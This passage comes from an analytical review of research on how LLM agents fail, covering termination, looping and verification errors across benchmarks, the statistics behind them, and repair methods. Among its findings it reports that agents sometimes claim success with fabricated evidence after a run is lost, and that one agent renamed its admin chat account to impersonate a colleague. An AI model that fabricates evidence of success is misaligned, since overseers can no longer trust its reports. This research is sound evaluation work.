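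The percentages in the same paper's appendix need more caution. The appendix lists one for each of the fourteen modes and describes them as prevalence rates across the researchers' own trajectories. But the figures for step repetition (15.7%), unawareness (12.4%) and premature termination (6.2%) match MAST's published shares to the decimal place, which would be very unlikely for different agents on different tasks. The list also includes 1.9% for ignoring another agent's input and 0.8% for withholding information from one, although the ITBench agent works alone.

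The percentages therefore appear to be quoted from MAST rather than measured, so they don't independently confirm its results. Jha and colleagues also use the group totals to argue that their own design eliminates the types of failure that account for over two-thirds of observed failures. If the totals come from MAST, they describe ChatDev, AG2 and the other systems MAST covered, not the ITBench agents.

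### Coding and phone agents

On programming tasks, recent studies mostly find that agents fail more often because they check their work poorly than because they stop at the wrong time. In *CLI-Universe*, Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran several models twice on each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. GPT-5.4 then labeled each failed run with the failure most responsible for the result, choosing one of nine labels similar to MAST modes.

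For the four large models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro), step repetition was the main failure in 0–7% of failed runs. The verification group, which includes premature termination, accounted for 47–60%. The other two labels in that group total 56% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Since the group never exceeds 60%, premature termination was the main failure in at most about 4% of Claude's failed runs and 3% of GPT's.

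Hua and colleagues describe their own 32-billion-parameter model as getting stuck in loops more often, while the larger models tended to skip the final check or check too little. Step repetition was the main failure in 23% of the smaller model's failed runs, and the verification group's share fell to 27%.

The figures for premature termination are low partly because GPT-5.4 had to choose one label when an agent had both stopped too early and failed to verify. In *BABA-Bench*, 71% of the unsuccessful runs ended with the agent calling "finish" while required work was still open. Differences in tasks and models explain some of the gap, but the studies also measure different things.

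*Meta-Task* (2026) examines 146 failed runs on terminal tasks. The largest category, at 47.3%, is "context compaction loss", where the harness summarises earlier parts of the run to save space and the agent loses track of an important requirement. Another 32.9% are flawed self-checks, and the remaining 29 runs (about 20%) fall into other categories. The sample excludes runs that hit the time limit. Agents stuck in loops are especially likely to hit it, so the sample probably underrepresents them. If an agent stops too early because it forgot a requirement, a scheme that labels the underlying problem will count the failure as lost context.

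Verification failures were also common in two studies of software repair on the benchmark SWE-bench. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, the most frequent failures of a single coding agent were shallow validation and misread root causes. *Ask Your Advisor*, which used MAST, found that verification failures were common in every set-up it compared. When something other than the agent decided when to consult the stronger model, the agent also often ignored the advice. Ignored advice was less of a problem on τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark. Part of the difference between set-ups comes from how much the models communicate, since an agent that never consults another model can't ignore its advice.

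*iOSWorld* (2026) sorts phone agents' failed runs with a simple rule based on length and score instead of a judge. Agents get at most 50 steps, and a failed run that uses all of them is labeled "budget exhausted". A failed run that stops earlier is a "premature stop" if it scores at least 0.67 and "gave up" if it scores lower.

One GPT-5.4 run was a premature stop. The agent correctly reported a taxi's fare and arrival time but stopped at the "Request" button without booking, and scored 0.80. Claude Opus abandoned a different task after 44 steps and scored 0.65, so its run counts as "gave up". A score 0.02 higher would have made it a premature stop. An annotator using MAST would probably mark both runs as premature termination.

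*iOSWorld* also has an automatic loop check, which flags three or more nearly identical actions in a row. It flagged 60 of 119 failed runs by a Qwen model (50%). *iOSWorld* doesn't use this check to divide up the stronger models' failures, because it also flags harmless behaviour such as scrolling down a page several times.

Some schemes can't be compared with MAST's figures at all. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* puts stopping too early and stopping too late in one category and splits step repetition into two, depending on whether the agent failed to make a new plan or ignored feedback.

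### From repeating to giving up?

An early comparison suggested that newer models repeat failed actions less often and abandon tasks prematurely more often. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later model, and gave each run one type of failure. Repeating failed actions accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures and 2 of o1's. Abandoning the task prematurely accounted for 8 of GPT-4's and 16 of o1's.

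The fall in repetition is very unlikely to be chance, even in such a small sample, but the rise in premature abandonment is much less certain. Each run has only one label, so a smaller share for repetition means a larger share for the other categories. Excluding repetition, premature abandonment accounts for 8 of GPT-4's 19 remaining failures (42%) and 16 of o1's 30 (53%), a difference that could easily be chance. The METR researchers also point out that o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures were on harder ones.

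Here are the METR results beside some of the newer ones:

| Failed runs | Labels per run | Repetition | Stopping too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, METR's tasks | One | 39% | 26% |
| o1, METR's tasks | One | 6% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | One | 0–7% | At most about 4% |
| 32-billion-parameter model, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | One | 23% | At most 27% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, ITBench | Several | 59% | – |
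| Kimi-K2, ITBench | Several | – | Probably at least 46% |
| 14 models, *BABA-Bench* | Recorded endings | – | 71% |

The newer data support the decline in repetition. Strong models now rarely fail mainly because they get stuck repeating something, though smaller models still often do. Strong models do still repeat steps, and when annotators can assign several labels, as on ITBench, repetition is common even in runs that succeed. METR's category was also narrower than MAST's, because it covered only the repetition of failed actions.

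Figures for giving up early show no similar agreement, ranging from at most 4% to 71%. Differences in labelling rules probably account for much of that range. Models from the same year also behave very differently on the same tasks. In *Mind2Act World*, for example, Gemini-4-Argon ended 92% of its episodes itself, compared with 43% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A proper test of the trend would run older and newer models on the same tasks, label their runs under the same rules, and compare failures only on tasks that both had failed.

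## Do the labels show what made a run fail?

A run can contain step repetition but fail for a different reason, as the museum run did. To find out which labelled behaviours cause failures, researchers have compared successful runs with failed ones, traced failures back to the step where the error began, and changed the systems to see whether they succeed more often.

### Labels in successful and failed runs

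A behaviour that causes failure should be more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Cemri and colleagues checked this for ChatDev and MetaGPT, without telling their LLM judge which runs had succeeded. They conclude that unawareness of termination conditions and information withholding appear almost only in failed runs and are probably critical. Missing and incorrect verification also appeared often in successful runs, so they call those failures non-fatal.

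The paper gives percentages without the number of runs behind them, but the percentages reveal it. For ChatDev, they are all multiples of 10% in the successful runs and of 5% in the failed ones, which fits 10 and 20 runs. For MetaGPT they are multiples of 1/12 and 1/18, which fits 12 and 18. Each system then has 30 runs, the number with human-checked outcomes that the paper lists for it. The counts are:

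| Runs with the label | ChatDev, 10 successful | ChatDev, 20 failed | MetaGPT, 12 successful | MetaGPT, 18 failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Premature termination | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Information withholding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Incorrect verification | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The claim about unawareness therefore rests on two runs in each system. Suppose the label had nothing to do with the outcome. Of the 60 runs, 38 failed, so the probability that all four labelled runs would be among the failures is

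(38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (60 × 59 × 58 × 57) ≈ 0.15

Premature termination and information withholding each have only two labelled runs. The probability that both of a label's runs would be failures by chance is 0.40, and it would have taken seven labelled runs, all failures, to bring this below 0.05. The judge's average false-positive rate of about 2.8% would alone produce about two labels in 60 runs.

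The evidence may be weaker still. With successful and failed runs added together, ChatDev and MetaGPT have the same number of labels for each of the fourteen modes, such as six for step repetition and seven for incorrect verification. Systems with such different designs are very unlikely to match this closely, and in another comparison in the same paper, MetaGPT has 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in two of the three groups. The table may have used one set of 30 labelled runs twice, split by each system's outcomes. If so, the finding about unawareness comes from only two runs, and the probability that both would be failures by chance is between 0.35 and 0.44.

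The ITBench runs offer a larger comparison. Sebin and colleagues list unawareness of termination conditions and premature termination among the "fatal" failures, and step repetition among those a run can survive. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had made much the same distinction two months earlier. The best evidence for it comes from Kimi-K2's runs, where both termination failures were apparently more than 40 percentage points more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Judging by the model's average score, perhaps 30 of its 105 runs succeeded. Even with so few successes, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

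Step repetition doesn't follow this pattern. Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Jha and colleagues give these figures just after a comparison that lists failed runs first, so they are easy to misread, but Sebin and colleagues confirm the order. They suggest that the model sometimes fails because it doesn't iterate enough. That is possible, but if about 75 of its 100 runs succeeded, the 12-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 22 points. The data show that repetition is a poor sign of failure, but not that it helps.

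Incorrect verification was much more common in failed runs than in successful ones for all three models. The gap was 52 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash. The label appeared in 83% of failed and 43% of successful runs for Kimi-K2, and in 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Sebin and colleagues call it the most prominent fatal flaw, yet they include it among the recoverable failures in their closing list. These descriptions are compatible if "fatal" means only that a label is more common in failed runs, but a developer would naturally take it to mean that the behaviour made the run fail.

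Such a gap can arise in several other ways, including from how the labels are defined. If an agent approves a correct answer after a careless check, an annotator has little reason to mark incorrect verification. Premature termination likewise requires missing information or an unmet objective. These labels would be more common in failed runs even if the behaviour behind them were equally common in successful ones.

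A hard task could also produce both the label and the failure. An agent that can't find the cause of a fault may search for longer, lose track of what it has done and eventually give up. Comparing successful and failed runs on the same task would remove much of this problem. The published comparison of labels pools all the incidents, but the ITBench data should allow a comparison within each incident, because Jha and colleagues ran each of the 35 three times. Gemini-3-Flash found the right cause at least once in 89% of incidents and every time in 51%, which leaves about 13 with mixed results.

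Finally, the labelled behaviour may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. An agent that has already made success impossible has no good moment to stop, so it may loop or quit. To test this, researchers need to know when in the run the error occurred.

### Where errors begin

Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated company where the error comes long before the end. An agent has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository is, then copy it and start a server. The agent is logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renames its own account "Alex Turner". Its question goes to somebody else, and the agent spends its last 81 turns reporting that no answer has arrived.

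An annotator using MAST would probably label this run as step repetition. A loop detector would have ended it much sooner, but the agent still wouldn't have had the repository, because it had asked the wrong person.

Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of the failure in 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and seven from MAST's human-labelled runs. They define the origin as the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure. They recorded the phase of work when it occurred (such as planning, acting or checking) and what it affected (such as the agent's beliefs, a tool interface or messages between agents). In the table, a "place of origin" is a combination of the two. They also sorted the origins into seven kinds.

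| MAST label | Runs | Places of origin | Most common kinds of origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 33 | 7 | Wrong decision (17), fabrication (7), misread or dropped result (6) |
| Premature termination | 22 | 11 | Wrong decision (8), tool interface (4), fabrication (3) |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 5 | 4 | Wrong decision (3), tool interface (1), coordination (1) |

The failures in the 95 runs started in only 15 different places, and the 22 runs that ended prematurely cover 11 of them. A random selection of 22 runs would cover about eight, so knowing that a run ended prematurely hardly narrows down where the failure started.

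Step repetition is a little more informative, since 33 runs chosen at random would cover about ten places and the 33 with repetition cover seven. Six of the ten runs that began with a misread or dropped result contained repetition, compared with about a third of all runs. This makes sense, because an agent that misreads a search result has a reason to search again, but with only ten runs the difference could also be chance. Five runs are too few to say anything about unawareness.

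Claude, a language model, assigned both the origins and the MAST labels, and Wang and colleagues report no human agreement check. This matters for the main result because random mistakes about origins would spread the recorded origins over more places and make the MAST labels look less informative than they are.

The only outside comparison is with Who&When, whose human annotators had marked the decisive step in each run, defined as the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude chose the same step in 40 of the 88 runs and came within one step in 52. This agreement is only moderate, since many of these runs have about ten steps. In 37 runs Claude placed the origin of the failure earlier, usually because the plan or the list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the agent later acted on.

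The median origin of failure came 18% of the way through a run. The instruction to find the earliest fault partly explains this early position, but not the long gap that followed. In the Who&When runs, the median gap between the origin and the failing output or the end of the run was two-thirds of the run's length.

Wang and colleagues also found that detecting a loop often didn't help. Magentic-One's orchestrator checks whether the team is looping, and it detected loops in a good share of the runs. It then made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken assumption behind the loop, so the loop came back in a different form. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error.

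They judged that a rule about stalling and stopping would have caught the problem in 38 of the 95 runs and been the most direct remedy in 14. They based these figures on reading the trajectories and did not rerun the agents with such a rule.

### Giving up and repeating after the run is lost

The evidence on timing is better for coding agents. *Failure as a Process* covers 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench by seven models from 2025, each in three different harnesses. Of these runs, 1,184 failed. Two people reviewed every failed run and settled its labels, starting from a model's draft. They marked three moments:

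- **The decisive error**, which determines the eventual failure. It doesn't have to be the first error in the run.
- **The point of no return**, after which the agent never gets back on course.
- **The first visible sign** that something is wrong.

The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point of no return at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16, in failed runs with a median length of 27 steps. Since the annotators weren't looking for the earliest fault, this is stronger evidence of early errors than Wang and colleagues' result. Agents usually had little time to recover, because the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, and 39% of failed runs had no gap.

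In one run, an agent tried to enter a repository at step 2. The command failed without printing an error, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built a website in the wrong directory and found out at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository.

The researchers then classified what each agent mainly did after the point of no return:

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
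|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up immediately | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Keeps repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

An annotator using MAST could mark premature termination for many runs in the first row and step repetition for many in the third. Together these rows cover a third of the failed runs. In the repetition cases, the decisive error had already happened and the agent was failing to get past it, so stopping the loop would have saved a lot of computation without completing the task. False claims of success follow a similar pattern, since 84% of the fabrication began at or after the point of no return.

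The argument is weaker for agents that gave up. A run counts as past the point of no return if no recovery followed, and an agent that quits can't recover. Some of these agents may have made an error they could have fixed in another five steps. Quitting would then have made the error permanent, even though the table lists quitting as happening after the point of no return. To settle this, someone would have to restart these runs from the last step and tell the agent to keep going.

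Errors were also common in successful runs, 71% of which recovered from at least one. Visible signs of error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But before the point of no return, 92% of the successful runs with such signs responded to at least one, compared with 37% of the failed ones. This comparison has the same weakness as the others, since errors on easier tasks may also be easier to understand. Still, it suggests that a record of how the agent responded to its errors is more useful than a list of them.

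### Changing who can stop the run

An intervention is a more direct test. If bad stopping rules cause failures, better rules should raise the success rate. Cemri and colleagues tried two changes to ChatDev and two to AG2.

One change to ChatDev's prompts allowed only the more senior agent to end a discussion, because the chief product officer had been ending some too early. A separate change made the whole process loop until the chief technology officer confirmed that the agents had dealt with every review comment, or the process reached a maximum number of rounds.

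| ChatDev version | Programming tasks solved, out of 32 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 (25.0%) | 89.6% |
| New prompts | 11 (34.4%) | 90.3% |
| Loop until approval | 13 (40.6%) | 91.5% |

The improvements on the 32 tasks are three and five extra successes. Even if the looping version solved every task the original had solved, five extra successes would give a p-value of about 0.06, and three would give 0.25. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, also shows small gains in the same order. The changes probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

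Neither change isolates the effect of the stopping rule. The new prompts also told the tester to look for edge cases and not to settle for superficial tests, and those instructions alone could have produced the extra successes. The loop also gave the agents more rounds to improve the program. The paper's main text attributes the larger gain to an added check against the task's high-level objective, whereas its appendix describes the loop.

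The AG2 experiment tested two changes on 200 school mathematics problems and repeated each test six times. The first change was a clearer prompt with a section on verification. The second replaced the original pair of agents with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and allowed only the verifier to end the conversation.

| AG2 version | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
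| New prompt | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Only the verifier can stop | 85.50% | 88.83% |

Giving the verifier control of the ending made no significant difference with GPT-4 (p = 0.4) but helped with GPT-4o (p = 0.03). If Cemri and colleagues used the usual paired Wilcoxon test, 0.03 is the smallest p-value possible with six repetitions, and it means the new version did better all six times. The repetitions all used the same 200 problems, so they show that the gain is repeatable on those problems, but not that it would be as large on others.

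The new prompt and the verifier's instructions both include a rule for problems that lack necessary data, and that rule would have ended the "Continue" exchange. But only the new prompt clearly improved the results with GPT-4. A sensible stopping rule is apparently not enough if the rest of the design doesn't suit the model.

Cemri and colleagues also counted failure labels before and after the changes. They report that changing the prompts and changing the structure both reduced failures across modes, and that changing the structure worked better in both systems. AG2's success rates don't match this ranking. The new prompt did much better than the new structure with GPT-4 and about equally well with GPT-4o, so fewer failure labels didn't reliably mean more correct answers.

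The same LLM judge labeled the runs from before and after the AG2 redesign. In the new design, the verifier writes an explicit marker when it has found the solution, which gives the judge a clear ending. The judge might then assign fewer termination labels even if the agents were no better at deciding when to stop. Human annotators who didn't know which version they were reading could rule this out.

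Sebin and colleagues mention improvements of up to 53% from stronger measures, such as an agent that keeps reminding the others of the state of the work and a state machine that enforces termination. They give one figure for both, so it doesn't show how much enforced termination contributed.

Jha and colleagues used ordinary code instead of the model to control the investigation. The code works through a map of the computer system, asks the model to assess one component at a time, and ends the investigation. By default, the model can assess the same component no more than five times. With GPT-5.1, recall of the true causes, judged over the majority of three runs, rose from 11% to 89%. The ordinary agent reached only 3% when given the same procedure as written instructions.

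That effect is much larger than any in the MAST experiments, and it suggests that code keeps an investigation on course far better than instructions do. But the code also controls the order of the investigation and the data the model receives, so the stopping rule may account for little of the effect. Jha and colleagues report accuracy for the new design but not failure labels, so it is also unknown whether termination errors became rarer.

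### Does a diagnosis help more than another try?

Agents don't behave the same way twice, so a failed run may succeed on a second attempt even if nobody has fixed anything. Luan and colleagues measured this with 536 failed runs from AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One on web tasks. Their four categories, condensed from MAST, are violated task constraints, repeated or stalled progress, unresolved runtime problems, and mismatches between plan, action and outcome. The second category combines step repetition with unawareness of termination conditions, and no category covers premature termination.

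People found the merged category, repetition or stalling, hard to apply. Its Fleiss' kappa was 0.37, compared with 0.69 to 0.72 for the other three. In the final labels, it applies to 288 of the 536 failed runs (54%) but is the main category, meaning the best-supported target for a repair, in only 69 (13%).

Their repair method works as follows:

1. A program records every response from the model and the tools during a run.
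2. Simple rules look for suspicious steps, such as a retry with no new parameters, and a language model confirms or rejects each one.
3. The program replays the recorded responses up to the chosen step, so that the agents arrive at the same point as before.
4. It adds a message that names the symptom and the evidence and asks the agent to reconsider. The run then continues live.

Luan and colleagues compared this with the same replay at a random step or the last step, giving a general instruction to check the work in both cases. They also compared it with complete reruns, including some in which they asked the agents to reflect on the failed answer or gave them general criticism.

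| Method | Attempts allowed | Runs repaired, out of 536 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a suspicious step, with the symptom | 1 | 108 (20.2%) |
| Return to a random step | 1 | 20 (3.7%) |
| Return to the last step | 1 | 7 (1.3%) |
| Plain rerun | Up to 3 | 37 (6.9%) |
| Rerun with self-reflection | Up to 3 | 23 (4.3%) |
| Rerun with general criticism | Up to 3 | 20 (3.7%) |

Guided repair worked almost three times as often as plain rerunning, with a third as many attempts, and was the best method on all three systems. General reflection and criticism did no better than plain rerunning. This is the strongest evidence so far that diagnosing a trajectory can help repair it.

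The experiment by Luan and colleagues doesn't show that the labels identify causes, and they don't claim that it does. They treat a category as a reason to intervene at a particular step, whether the error began there or the step only reveals an earlier one. They also tested the choice of step and the message together. The method favours early steps that the agents can redo, so much of the benefit may come from restarting at a good step, and naming the symptom may add little. Sending the general instruction at the same suspicious steps would separate the effect of the step from that of the message.

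A repaired run can also succeed by luck. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, with the model's temperature set to zero to reduce randomness. Even so, 85 of the 162 attempts failed, and 39 of the 54 runs failed at least once. In another case, a CrewAI system was asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. It never obtained the weather data. On a plain rerun it answered 30%, admitting that it had relied on general historical patterns, and the grader accepted the answer. Some of the guided repairs may also have been lucky, but chance alone can't explain why there were 108 of them and only 20 from random steps.

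The results for guided repair aren't broken down by category, so they don't show whether pointing out a repetition helps an agent stop repeating itself. The experiment also didn't test premature termination directly. The closest test was the return to the last step, which rescued only seven runs. It should have rescued more if many of these runs had failed only because the agent stopped too soon, although its message didn't specify the missing work.
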